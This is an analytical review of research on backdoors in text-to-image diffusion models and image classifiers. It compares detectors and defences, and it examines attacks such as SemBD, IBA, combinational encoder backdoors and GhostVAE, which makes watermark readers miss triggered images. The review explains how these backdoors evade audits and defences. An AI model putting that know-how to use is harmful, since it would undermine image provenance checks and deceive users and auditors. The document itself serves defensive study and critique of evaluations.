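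Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, start from what clean prompts normally do. Their detector, NDDL, summarises each denoising step t in a list r(t) of measurements. Four kinds describe the attention maps, four the latent and four the predicted noise. They include how concentrated the attention is and how quickly the latent is changing. A neural network trained only on clean prompts predicts the next list, r̂(t+1), and the error is

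E(t) = (1/d) · ‖r(t+1) − r̂(t+1)‖²

where d is the length of the list. NDDL averages the error over short windows, five steps long in the main tests, and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. This prevents a brief disturbance from disappearing in the average of 50 steps. The threshold is the mean score of clean prompts plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

A simple bound shows when this should work. Suppose the network's prediction is never wrong by more than η for normal denoising, and the backdoor moves a step a distance δ from where normal denoising would put it. The prediction error, measured as a distance, is then at most η for a clean prompt and at least δ − η for a triggered one. These ranges are certain not to overlap only if δ is more than 2η. A backdoor with a smaller δ may still be detectable, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

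NDDL classified 96.8 to 99.0 per cent of prompts correctly in tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which used 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoiser is a transformer instead of a U-Net, it classified 91.2 per cent correctly in a test with Rickrolling. Against BadT2I, combining the three kinds of measurements gave an accuracy of 99.0 per cent, compared with 63.5 for attention alone, 59.5 for the latent alone and 58.7 for the noise alone.

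NDDL can also look for the trigger by replacing each word with several bland ones and checking whether the score falls. It found every trigger token in 98.8 per cent of prompts when the trigger was one token, and in 89.2 per cent when it was a sentence.

*Backdoor Sentinel* uses a simpler signal, the difference between the noise predictions at adjacent steps. An auditor can compute this from the service's logs, so the supplier can keep the model's weights secret. The AUC was above 95 per cent for three attacks, but around 80 per cent for EvilEdit and for a backdoor that used personalisation, a quick way to teach a generator a new concept.

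The papers disagree about how well the older detectors work, as their AUC figures for EvilEdit show. T2IShield's two figures are for FTT and CDA.

| Detector | Tests of SET | *Backdoor Sentinel* | Tests of NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 49.0 | 49.5 | 62.2 |
| T2IShield | 36.3 / 45.0 | 53.6 / 50.1 | 85.8 |
| NaviT2I | 70.8 | 74.8 | 95.5 |

The first two papers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and similar captions. The NDDL paper used version 1.5 and prompts from real users, which may explain part of the gap. In any case, a detection rate from one paper can't be taken as a fixed property of the detector.

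### When the trigger changes only part of the picture

UFID relies on the trigger dominating the picture, and T2IShield relies on it dominating the attention maps. Both assumptions fit a backdoor that produces the same thing whatever the prompt describes. They fit EvilEdit much less well, because it can replace the cat in a picture with a zebra and leave everything else unchanged.

UFID alters a prompt and checks whether the resulting pictures are unusually similar, so it can miss a backdoor that changes only one object in the picture. Suppose the prompt is "a beautiful cat on a red sofa" and "beautiful cat" is a trigger that makes the model draw a zebra instead. If UFID changes the sofa to a park bench, the background changes as it would for a clean prompt. All the pictures contain a zebra, but pictures from altered versions of a clean prompt would all contain a cat, so the similarity isn't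 unusual. *Backdoor Sentinel* gives this explanation for UFID's weak results against BadT2I and EvilEdit. In the paper's tests, UFID's AUC was 98.0 per cent for VillanDiffusion, which tends to produce nearly the same picture every time, but 45.2 per cent for BadT2I with a single-token trigger.

A backdoor that imposes a style can cause the same difficulty. If it turns every triggered picture black and white, the pictures share a colour scheme but can show different things. A similarity measure that responds mainly to content may miss the backdoor.

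NaviT2I depends less on the whole picture, but it does depend on timing because it checks the first denoising step. Its AUC was 65.8 per cent against the personalisation backdoor, which caused only small disturbances early in denoising and larger ones later. NDDL worked best in the middle of the process, from step 16 to step 30, while SET worked best with the first five steps. A detector that monitors one stage can therefore miss a backdoor that acts mostly at another.

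### Triggers without a telltale word

*Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented IBA, a backdoor attack triggered by a sentence structure instead of a particular word or character. The attack succeeded on 97.5 per cent of triggered prompts. FTT flagged 3.0 per cent of those prompts, CDA 0.5 per cent and UFID 0.75 per cent, so the three detection methods missed more than 98 per cent on average.

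The same detectors flagged 9.6, 6.3 and 15.4 per cent of prompts on the original model, which had no backdoor, so they flagged triggered prompts less often than ordinary ones. Two of the three detectors, FTT and CDA, are versions of T2IShield, so these results are narrower evidence than three unrelated detectors would provide. In these tests, the detectors caught the older EvilEdit almost as rarely, at rates of 4, 1 and 4 per cent, although its attack worked only 76 per cent of the time.

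Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, later tested IBA with NaviT2I, which flagged 83 per cent of the triggered prompts. Another test in the same paper casts doubt on that success. NaviT2I caught 76.8 per cent of IBA's triggered prompts, but its overall accuracy was only 46.3 per cent, so it must have wrongly flagged more than half of the clean prompts, whatever the mix of the two. The paper may also have tested a poor copy of IBA, since the attack succeeded only 66 per cent of the time and damaged ordinary pictures far more than in its developers' own tests.

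Chen and colleagues also built SemBD, a backdoor that responds to a prompt's meaning. In one example, any prompt describing a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden triggers it. The backdoor worked for all of 100 new phrasings. The table shows the percentage of SemBD's triggered prompts that each detector flagged and the percentage of prompts it flagged on a model without a backdoor.

| Detector | Model without a backdoor | SemBD |
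|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| UFID | 18.7 | 20.1 |
| T2IShield, FTT | 11.4 | 25.8 |
| T2IShield, CDA | 5.4 | 2.0 |

Only FTT flagged SemBD clearly more often than it flagged the clean model, and it still missed about three quarters of the triggered prompts. No single word is the trigger, so masking or replacing one word may not reveal it. There are no published results for SET or NDDL on SemBD, or for NDDL on IBA.

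The SemBD backdoor is in the denoiser's cross-attention layers, so an auditor who checks only the text encoder would find nothing wrong. Users could still activate it by accident, because prompts that contain only part of the trigger sometimes set it off. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it activated in 17.8 per cent of cases when the prompt left out the scene but kept the rest of the trigger's meaning. On SDXL, it activated in 37.8 per cent of cases when the prompt left out the subject. It never activated on unrelated prompts.

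### Rewriting every prompt

*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent the trigger from working without deciding whether a prompt contains one. It uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before the text encoder receives it. The new wording should have a different literal meaning but produce a similar picture, and include a few unobtrusive extra details. For example, "latte coffee" might become "beige beverage".

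Replacing words in a prompt with ordinary synonyms often doesn't stop a backdoor, because wording similar to the trigger can also activate it. Changing "beautiful cat" to "pretty neko" still produced the zebra the attacker wanted. In one EvilEdit test, the attack succeeded every time after synonym replacement and 99 to 100 per cent of the time after simple paraphrasing. With PEPPER, it succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time.

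The next table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for longer prompts, as the percentage of pictures that CLIP classifies as matching the attacker's target. Textual Inversion is a backdoor that makes the text encoder treat a chosen phrase as a different concept.

| Attack and trigger | T2IShield | UFID | PEPPER | UFID and PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, an Oriya letter | 0 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
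| Rickrolling, an Armenian letter | 16 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 40 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 95 | 0 | 81 | 9 |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 34 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

PEPPER worked very well against the text-encoder attacks. That makes sense for look-alike letters, since a language model that rewrites the sentence is unlikely to keep an odd character. The "latte coffee" backdoor, which is in the denoiser, still succeeded 81 per cent of the time, or 73 per cent when GPT-4o judged the pictures. UFID stopped that attack completely, so the two methods complement each other. The low success rates for EvilEdit are weak evidence that a defence worked, because Chew and colleagues report that the attack already failed on long prompts without one.

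Rewriting prompts has a drawback for every user, including those whose model has no backdoor. Picture quality was somewhat worse with PEPPER than with T2IShield by the usual measure, and a user who wanted a latte might get a different pale drink. No published work tests PEPPER on IBA or SemBD. Replacing a word with a phrase for something visually similar may not help if the new prompt still describes the scene that activates SemBD.

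### Damage to prompts without a trigger

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, found that a poisoned text encoder can also mishandle some ordinary prompts. They used a Rickrolling backdoor that adds a black-and-white style when the trigger is present. Given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the model produced a colour picture, because the backdoor had damaged the encoder's normal handling of that style.

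Their measure, the semantic drift score, compares the vectors that a clean and a backdoored encoder return for the same prompt x:

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_backdoored(x))

A score of 0 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects, such as a woman or a bridge, with six ways of asking for the target style, and compared these 120 prompts with 120 that used neutral words such as "photo". The average drift for prompts related to the target was 9.4 times that for neutral prompts when the target was black-and-white, 3.2 times when it was a blurry style, and 1.5 times when it was a dog.

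They also used a separate, clean CLIP model to measure how well the pictures matched the prompts. For the black-and-white backdoor, the match was significantly worse on style-related prompts than on neutral ones, with some scores falling by about a third. For the dog backdoor, the difference was not significant (p = 0.83).

Ordinary tests can miss this damage because few prompts involve the affected style. If 1 per cent of test prompts specify black and white and each scores 0.10 lower, the average falls by only 0.001. Chen and Zhu also argue that erasing the trigger's effect doesn't repair the surrounding damage, so a treated encoder could still mishandle these prompts.

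Drift could help an auditor find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The auditor would run thousands of prompts covering many styles and objects through both encoders, then look for a topic with unusually high drift. This takes little compute because it requires only the text encoders, not the denoiser.

The score isn't yet a proven test. It requires a clean version of the same encoder, and Chen and Zhu chose their prompts knowing the attacker's target. They report neither a detection threshold nor a false-alarm rate. Fine-tuning without a backdoor also causes drift. For example, training an encoder on medical images would probably change how it handles medical terms more than how it handles landscapes.

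The test would also miss some backdoors. The drift for the dog target was only modestly higher than for neutral prompts. Chen and Zhu studied a Textual Inversion backdoor, which changes only the vector of a single token in the encoder, and found almost no damage to other prompts. A backdoor entirely in the denoiser causes no drift in the text encoder.

An auditor who has no clean encoder for comparison could request images in many styles and use an independent model to check whether each image matches the requested style. But a generator without a backdoor also draws some styles badly, so a poor match would only show which styles to examine more closely.

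### Backdoors split between two components

Developers often download a text encoder from one supplier and a diffusion model from another, for example to support a new language or a particular style. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that acts only when a particular text encoder and a particular diffusion model are used together. Jiang, He and colleagues say that if either is used with a normal version of the other, the backdoor stays dormant even when the prompt contains the trigger.

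Testing each component with a trusted counterpart would miss this backdoor. An auditor might combine a suspect text encoder with a trusted diffusion model, so that any strange picture must come from the encoder, but the pictures would be normal. Testing the suspect diffusion model with a trusted encoder would also produce normal pictures, so the auditor would approve both parts.

The encoder must still send a signal that its partner responds to, so comparing its vectors with a clean encoder's might reveal a difference that isn't visible in the pictures. But the auditor would have to test a prompt containing the trigger, or hope that the backdoor also shifts the vectors for ordinary prompts.

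Testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work. A platform with 20 text encoders and 30 compatible diffusion models hosts 50 components but has 600 possible pairs to test. It could test only the pairs that developers deploy, as long as it repeats the test whenever a developer replaces either component.

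## What happened when seventeen defences were tried on a backdoored VAE encoder?

Liu and colleagues call their backdoor GhostVAE. The backdoored encoder works normally on ordinary images, but if a watermarked image contains the trigger, the watermark reader doesn't detect the watermark. USENIX, which runs a large annual computer security conference, scheduled the study for 12 August 2026.

Liu and colleagues backdoored the encoders of three image generators (Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and Flux) and tested the attack with the Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and PRC watermarks, using 1,000 prompts. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) on clean watermarked images and the attack success rate (ASR) on triggered ones, both as percentages.

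| Generator | Watermark | TPR, original encoder | TPR, backdoored encoder | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Tree-Ring | 96.8 | 93.5 | 88.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Gaussian Shading | 95.9 | 98.7 | 86.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PRC | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SDXL | Tree-Ring | 98.1 | 90.1 | 97.1 |
| SDXL | Gaussian Shading | 98.6 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| SDXL | PRC | 94.0 | 86.4 | 99.0 |
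| Flux | Tree-Ring | 94.5 | 94.0 | 99.1 |
| Flux | Gaussian Shading | 99.8 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| Flux | PRC | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.0 |

The average TPR was 94.4 per cent with the backdoored encoders and 97.5 per cent with the original ones. The backdoored encoders had an average ASR of 94.6 per cent. The reader found a watermark in at most 0.3 per cent of unwatermarked images with the original encoders and at most 0.1 per cent with the backdoored ones.

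The backdoor barely affected picture restoration either. When Liu and colleagues encoded and decoded 200 clean images, the average PSNR (higher is better) fell from 35.03 to 34.98 decibels. That is a rise of roughly 1 per cent in mean squared error, compared with about 16 per cent for the backdoored autoencoder that Salem and colleagues trained on faces.

The ASR also depends on how strict the watermark reader is. For Gaussian Shading on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the study lists a threshold of 1.00. If this is the share of message bits that must be correct, which would suit the way this watermark works, the reader rejects an image if even one of its 256 bits is wrong. A much more lenient reader would still almost never raise a false alarm. An image without the watermark would match 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so a threshold of 180 correct bits would be 6.5 standard deviations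 above that average. Liu and colleagues report how many images the reader missed, not how many bits were wrong, so a more lenient reader might have recognised some of the triggered images counted here as evasions.

### What the seventeen defences were

Seven of the defences disturb the image. They are noise, JPEG compression, resizing, cropping, rotation, diffusion-based purification, and uploading the image to the social network X and downloading it again. Another seven change the encoder. Three prune it, three fine-tune it, and one replaces it with a different encoder, which weakened the attack considerably. The remaining three, activation clustering, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test and Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), examine the latent space.

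Clustering, the KS test and MNTD are the only detectors in the list, and MNTD is the only one an auditor could use to detect a backdoored encoder before anyone has used the trigger.

Most of the tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the PRC watermark, the combination on which GhostVAE did best. Its TPR of 100 per cent makes the results easier to interpret, because any failure to read the watermark in a clean image must be due to the defence. But the results may not carry over to SDXL, where the backdoor damaged ordinary watermark reading, or to Flux, whose latents have sixteen channels instead of four. Of the detection and removal methods, only clustering has results for SDXL, and none has results for Flux.

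### Disturbing the images

Liu and colleagues tested each disturbance on 100 images. They also tested a less robust trigger, which helps show whether a disturbance was strong enough to break any trigger at all. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

| Disturbance | TPR | ASR, less robust trigger | ASR, final trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 0.03 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
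| JPEG, quality 80 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| JPEG, quality 40 | 86 | 32 | 100 |
| Resizing by a factor of 0.85 | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| Rotation by 0.5 degrees | 99 | 95 | 100 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Crop keeping 98 per cent | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| DiffPure, 5 steps | 87 | 29 | 100 |
| DiffPure, 15 steps | 53 | 54 | 99 |
| Posting on X | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The ASR counts every missed watermark, whatever caused the miss. After a crop that keeps 98 per cent of the image, the TPR is only 2 per cent, so the reader misses the watermark in 98 of 100 images even without a trigger. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the backdoor from an ASR of 100 per cent after such a crop. Rotation by 1 degree causes the same problem, with a TPR of 20 per cent. The reader is probably so sensitive because it compares the recovered noise with the PRC code position by position, and a small crop or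 rotation shifts the positions.

JPEG compression at quality 80 is much more informative. The reader missed 2 of 100 clean images after compression, but all 100 triggered ones. After a round trip through X, it missed none of the clean images and again all of the triggered ones. These results show that the trigger survives ordinary handling, so a platform can't count on its usual image processing to break it. (With 100 misses out of 100, the true rate is very likely above 96 per cent.)

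DiffPure, the purification method, shows how the plain ASR can mislead. Against the less robust trigger, the ASR rose from 29 per cent after five denoising steps to 54 per cent after fifteen, as if stronger purification helped the attacker. But the reader also recognised fewer clean images, 53 instead of 87. The corrected ASR from *Fine-Pruning* compares the share of images recognised with the trigger to the share recognised without it:

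- after five steps: 1 − 71/87 = 18 per cent
- after fifteen steps: 1 − 46/53 = 13 per cent

DiffPure had therefore removed most of that trigger's effect, and the ASR rose because DiffPure damaged the watermark. This calculation assumes the same TPR for both triggers, since the study lists only one value. For the final trigger, the corrected ASR after fifteen steps is 1 − 1/53 = 98 per cent, so this trigger kept nearly its full effect even though DiffPure alone had hidden almost half of the watermarks.

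Only JPEG compression and DiffPure disabled the less robust trigger. It still worked on at least 97 per cent of images after noise, resizing or the round trip through X, so the final trigger's success in those three tests is only weak evidence of greater robustness. Liu and colleagues could have added more noise, but the TPR had already fallen to 86 per cent at the strongest level they tried.

None of these tests looked for the trigger itself. The trigger changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255, so people are unlikely to notice it. But the pattern is the same in every image, so a platform that collected many triggered images could average them, which would partly cancel out the pictures and leave the pattern. Whether this works in practice is unknown, and it would only help after users had started to use the trigger.

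### Pruning and fine-tuning

The three pruning methods had similar results. As Liu and colleagues deleted more channels, the reader recognised fewer clean watermarks, while the ASR stayed high apart from a brief, minor dip. They did look for stronger settings here, trying ten thresholds for channel Lipschitz pruning and nine for adversarial neuron pruning (ANP).

Because the TPR also fell, the results support only the conclusion that no setting removed the backdoor while keeping the reader working well. They don't show whether heavily pruned encoders still had a backdoor.

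Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with all three watermarks. Each method trained the VAE for 10 passes over 8,000 clean images with a learning rate of 0.00001.

Plain fine-tuning provides the clearest evidence that the backdoor survived. With Gaussian Shading and PRC, the TPR stayed high and the ASR fell only slightly, so the backdoor still worked. With Tree-Ring, both rates fell a little. A lower TPR means the reader misses more clean watermarks, which should raise the ASR, other things being equal. The fall in ASR therefore suggests that fine-tuning weakened the trigger somewhat.

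With Gaussian Shading and PRC, FT-SAM did about the same as plain fine-tuning. With Tree-Ring, the TPR dropped sharply midway through training and then partly recovered, while the ASR rose and then fell slightly. The damaged reader probably caused at least part of the rise in ASR.

I-BAU badly reduced the TPR for all three watermarks, and the ASR rose to nearly 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that I-BAU damaged the reader without removing the backdoor. The damage is clear, but the ASR from a reader this damaged can't show whether the backdoor remained.

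Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves have a better option, which doesn't require a working watermark reader. Because they know the trigger, they can measure how far it moves each latent before and after a defence, and compare that with how far it moves the latents of a clean encoder.

They don't report trying stronger fine-tuning. They report only one learning rate and one number of passes, ten over 8,000 images, which makes 80,000 training examples. They say they used fewer passes than the default because training a VAE takes so long. Zhu and colleagues used about 250,000 examples when they tested plain fine-tuning on a CIFAR-10 classifier, a much simpler network. Wu and Wang found that the learning rate can also matter a lot for classifiers.

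These numbers don't transfer directly to a VAE encoder, and the backdoor might well survive longer training. Stronger training could also ruin the watermark reader first, as I-BAU did. But the ASR was already falling slightly under plain fine-tuning, so it would have been worth training longer to see whether it kept falling.

It's also unclear how well the six adapted methods work on VAE encoders in general. Liu and colleagues used fifty encoders with a simple, older backdoor to compare weights, but they don't report whether pruning or fine-tuning removes that backdoor. If the methods can't remove even a simple backdoor, GhostVAE's survival is weak evidence that it is resistant.

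### Looking for the backdoor in the latents

To test activation clustering, Liu and colleagues used 500 clean watermarked images and the same 500 images with the trigger. They compressed the encoder's final activations to 256 or 512 numbers per image, split the 1,000 results into two groups with k-means, and measured the percentage of images in the right group. Clustering was about as good as guessing. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it scored 52.6 per cent with 256 numbers and 50.1 per cent with 512, and on SDXL it scored 50.0 and 50.1 per cent. The lowest possible score was 50 per cent, because they labelled the two groups in whichever way gave the better result.

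This shows that the trigger isn't the main difference between the images, though it may still be a smaller one. Each picture appears twice, once with the trigger and once without. If k-means splits the images by brightness or subject, it will tend to put both copies in the same group. The score is exactly 50 per cent if it does this for every picture.

The weaker compression probably also made detection harder. The original method reduces the activations to about ten numbers per image, while Liu and colleagues kept 256. They used independent component analysis, which normally scales every component to the same variance, so a component that separated clean from triggered images perfectly would account for only 0.4 per cent of the total variance. K-means could easily miss it.

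The KS test had a different problem, as it flagged clean images as well as triggered ones. It compared the latents of 1,000 clean images with those of 1 to 100 new images, which were either all clean or all triggered. At a significance level of 5 per cent, it always rejected the hypothesis that the two sets of latents came from the same distribution.

That was almost inevitable because a latent has so many values. Even if all 16,384 were independent, the test would reject a single new image if the cumulative curves differed by more than about 1.36/√16,384 ≈ 0.011, and 100 new images if they differed by more than about 0.0011.

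The KS test result doesn't show that the latents of triggered images remain "statistically indistinguishable" from those of clean ones, although Liu and colleagues take it as further evidence of this. It shows only that the standard 5 per cent threshold is useless for telling the two apart. If the gap were 0.05 for a typical clean image and 0.15 for a typical triggered one, the test would reject both, but a defender could easily distinguish them by comparing the gaps. Liu and colleagues would have had to report the size of the gaps for clean and triggered images to show whether the latents differ.

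They also plotted the distribution of latent values for 1,000 images with and without the trigger, and for each generator the two curves look alike. This is better evidence than the KS test, but the plots pool the values from all the images.

MNTD is the most relevant test for an auditor. Liu and colleagues trained its detector on 100 clean and 100 backdoored encoders, then tested it on 20 new clean encoders and 20 new ones backdoored with GhostVAE. It labelled all 40 as clean. Since it missed all 20 backdoored encoders, its true detection rate is probably below 14 per cent.

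The significance of this result depends on which backdoors the detector was trained on, and the paper appears to give conflicting accounts of them. In the description of the MNTD test, the 100 backdoored training encoders contained GhostVAE. The later description of the weight comparison refers back to that passage, but describes its encoders as having a simple, older type of backdoor.

If the detector had been trained on 100 examples of GhostVAE and still missed all 20 new ones, that would be strong evidence that the encoders' outputs contain no sign of the backdoor, or it would suggest that the training had failed. If it had been trained only on simple backdoors, the result would be much less surprising. It would show that training on older backdoors doesn't enable a detector to recognise a new one, and a defender with examples of GhostVAE might do better.

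The second reading seems more likely. A detector that had learned what simple backdoors look like would probably classify every GhostVAE encoder as clean. In the study's comparison of weights, only the encoders with simple backdoors stood out from the clean ones, and the same may be true of the encoders' outputs. Liu and colleagues could have made the result easier to interpret by also testing the detector on new encoders with simple backdoors. Detecting those would have shown that its training had worked.

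### Watermarks missed without a trigger

GhostVAE left one trace that a defender can measure without knowing the trigger. On SDXL, the TPR on clean images fell from 98.6 to 87.0 per cent with Gaussian Shading, from 98.1 to 90.1 per cent with Tree-Ring and from 94.0 to 86.4 per cent with PRC. Liu and colleagues describe only the Gaussian Shading drop as notable, and consider it acceptable because 87.0 per cent is still high.

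Out of 1,000 clean images with Gaussian Shading, the watermark reader would miss 14 with the original encoder and 130 with the backdoored one. An auditor would usually notice the difference with even 100 images, since they could expect about one miss with the original encoder and thirteen with the backdoored one.

This comparison requires the original encoder, which is public for SDXL but might not exist outside the company for a closed product.

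The drop also doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. Harmless fine-tuning might cause a similar drop, and the study doesn't report the TPR of SDXL encoders fine-tuned without a backdoor. Chen and Zhu similarly found that text encoders handled some ordinary prompts worse after poisoning, but they don't report results for text encoders fine-tuned without a backdoor either.

On the other generators, the trace was weaker or absent. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the TPR fell by 3.3 points for Tree-Ring but rose by 2.8 points for Gaussian Shading. Both changes are too large to be due to chance if each rate comes from 1,000 images, so an auditor should look for differences in either direction. With PRC, both encoders had a TPR of 100 per cent. On Flux, no rate changed by more than half a point.

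An auditor also has to use the same threshold for both encoders and check the false positive rate. The study's test of different thresholds shows why, although its description seems to contain a mistake. The text says the test concerns Gaussian Shading on SDXL, with a normal threshold of 0.67, but the list of thresholds gives 0.98 for that combination and 0.67 for Tree-Ring.

The results also look like Tree-Ring's. When Liu and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70, the TPR rose from 73.0 to 99.6 per cent. This fits Tree-Ring, which accepts an image if its distance from the stored pattern is below the threshold. With Gaussian Shading, a higher threshold should make the reader stricter and lower the TPR.

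If the numbers are for Tree-Ring, raising the threshold from 0.67 to 0.70 more than made up for the loss of clean watermarks. But the false positive rate rose from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent, so the watermark reader would wrongly detect a watermark in about 13 of every 1,000 images without one. The attack success rate was still 92.5 per cent.

### Untested detectors and outside checks

Liu and colleagues neither tested nor cited DECREE, DeDe or BackdoorIDS, three detectors built for encoders instead of classifiers. DECREE (Feng and colleagues, 2023) and DeDe (2024) were available, but BackdoorIDS dates from 2026 and may have appeared too late to include.

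The claim that GhostVAE escapes detection therefore rests on three detectors and a visual comparison of weights, and the results for the KS test and MNTD are hard to interpret.

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated the paper's results. The only public reaction appears to be four short comments on the forum zknews. They don't name the paper or report any tests, but they fit its subject. The commenters discuss whether a watermark should be called robust if it fails when someone tampers with the encoder. One argues that the term covers only ordinary edits and recompression.

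USENIX also lets researchers submit the code for their accepted papers to reviewers, who check whether it works and reproduces the results. A June 2026 version of the list at secartifacts doesn't include GhostVAE, but this doesn't count against the study, because the assessment is optional and the reviewers still had decisions to make after June.

Liu and colleagues withheld their finished triggers and backdoored encoders, but they published the scripts for the defence tests. Other researchers could use the scripts to try longer fine-tuning, or to test the six removal methods on the simple backdoor first.

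## Why can an attack leave no visible mark in any of the three spaces?

Each defence in the previous sections tests for a symptom that known backdoors happened to have. Neural Cleanse looks for one class with an unusually small trigger, channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) for a few channels that amplify too much, and DECREE for triggered images with nearly identical embeddings. A backdoor need not have any of these symptoms, because by definition it only has to leave the network's behaviour unchanged on ordinary inputs and change it when the trigger is present.

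The symptoms come from the attacker's goal or from the way the attacker trained the network. For example, triggered embeddings crowd together because the attacker has a single target, but an attacker trying to evade a watermark doesn't need one.

A backdoored network necessarily has different weights from the clean network and gives the wrong output for a triggered input. To observe these differences directly, a defender needs the clean network to compare weights against or a triggered input to test. Defenders who have neither look for symptoms instead.

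Until recently, evidence from classifiers suggested that attackers can't hide every sign of a backdoor at once. Making a trigger invisible in the image might require stronger reactions inside the network, in which case a defender who checks all three spaces would always find something.

### Twelve attacks against seventeen defences

Xu and colleagues tested twelve attacks on classifiers against seventeen defences in 2025. Only five of these defences are among the seventeen that Liu and colleagues used. Nine of Xu and colleagues' defences prune or fine-tune the network, five detect backdoored models, two detect triggered inputs, and one controls the training. Most of the tests used a ResNet-18 classifier and CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as defeated if its attack success rate (ASR) fell below 60 per cent.

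The table gives the ASR in per cent for five of the older attacks and for Grond, which Xu and colleagues built. ANP stands for adversarial neuron pruning.

| Attack | What it was designed to hide | No defence | ANP | CLP | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | trigger in the image | 99.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| IAD | trigger in the image | 97.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 15.7 |
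| SSDT | difference in the latent space | 90.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| Adap-Blend | difference in the latent space | 99.7 | 67.7 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 22.4 | 37.3 |
| Narcissus | false labels in the training data | 99.6 | 49.2 | 97.8 | 92.9 | 24.0 | 51.7 |
| Grond | all three spaces | 98.0 | 94.0 | 87.9 | 94.3 | 80.1 | 93.9 |

At least one weight-based method defeated each of the twelve older attacks on CIFAR-10, and FT-SAM brought the success rates of all twelve below 25 per cent. Xu and colleagues found that adding the trigger made some neurons in the backdoored networks react far more strongly than any in a clean one. They suspect that attacks with invisible triggers depend on especially influential internal features because the triggers change the image so little. That would support the objection, since hiding the backdoor in one space would make it more conspicuous in another.

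However, the defender has to choose a method without being able to measure the attack success rate (ASR). CLP practically eliminated WaNet but had no effect on Adap-Blend. FT-SAM did well on CIFAR-10 but much worse on ImageNet200, a set of photographs in 200 classes, where it left the ASR at 76 per cent for SSDT, 83 per cent for Narcissus and 99 per cent for AdvDoor, another older attack. None of the three methods tried on that dataset (FT-SAM, I-BAU and CLP) brought AdvDoor's ASR below 60 per cent. The symptom in the weights was therefore already unreliable for attacks that were not designed to hide there.

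Grond was designed to be hard to detect in a model's parameters. On CIFAR-10, its attack success rate averaged 91.7 per cent after the four pruning methods and 93.4 per cent after the five fine-tuning methods. The corresponding averages for Narcissus, the most resistant of the older attacks, were 84.5 and 64.2 per cent. Three methods were also tried on two other datasets, and Grond's success rate after them averaged 92.2 per cent on ImageNet200 and 86.4 per cent on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. Its lowest result was 71.8 per cent, after FT-SAM on GTSRB. Xu and colleagues report that Grond also evaded all seven detectors.

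The researchers then added the part of Grond that concerns the weights to older attacks, and most of these also became harder to remove. The conspicuous neurons therefore came from how attackers had trained their networks, and a backdoor could work without such neurons.

Xu and colleagues didn't need a separate measure to hide Grond in the latent space. They think hiding it in the other two spaces was enough, because a network's internal values depend on its input and weights. If they are right, checking all three spaces helps less than it seems to. Suppose a detector in each space misses 20 per cent of backdoors. Together, the three would miss only 0.8 per cent if their misses were independent, but still 20 per cent if the same backdoors evaded all of them.

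Grond is an attack on classifiers with a single target class. Its success against known defences doesn't show that it would evade a new one, but it does answer the objection, at least for the symptoms these defences look for.

### Pooled and paired comparisons

In the latent space, a defender who has all the relevant numbers can still miss the backdoor by comparing them as a collection instead of image by image. Suppose the suspect encoder gives each image in a set the latent of another image, using each latent once. With three images and one number per latent, a reference encoder might return 1, 2 and 3, and the suspect encoder 2, 3 and 1. Every image then has the wrong latent, even though both encoders return the same collection of numbers.

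The histogram of all the values is therefore identical for the two encoders, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is 0. The average latent, the direction of greatest variation and the groups that a clustering method could find are also identical. A test cannot detect the fault if it ignores which image each latent belongs to.

A paired comparison detects it immediately. The defender runs the same image through both encoders and computes the correlation between the two latents, u and v:

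r = Σ (u(i) − ū)(v(i) − v̄) / √(Σ (u(i) − ū)² · Σ (v(i) − v̄)²)

Here ū and v̄ are the averages of the numbers in each latent. The correlation r is 1 if the encoders return the same latent, and close to 0 if the suspect encoder returns the latent of an unrelated image. With 16,384 independent values, chance correlations have a standard deviation of 1/√16,384 = 1/128, or about 0.008, so a single image is enough to tell these cases apart.

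In real latents, neighbouring values are similar, and pictures with similar compositions have similar latents, so correlations between different images would vary more than this. An encoder fine-tuned without a backdoor would also score slightly below 1. The two cases should still be easy to tell apart.

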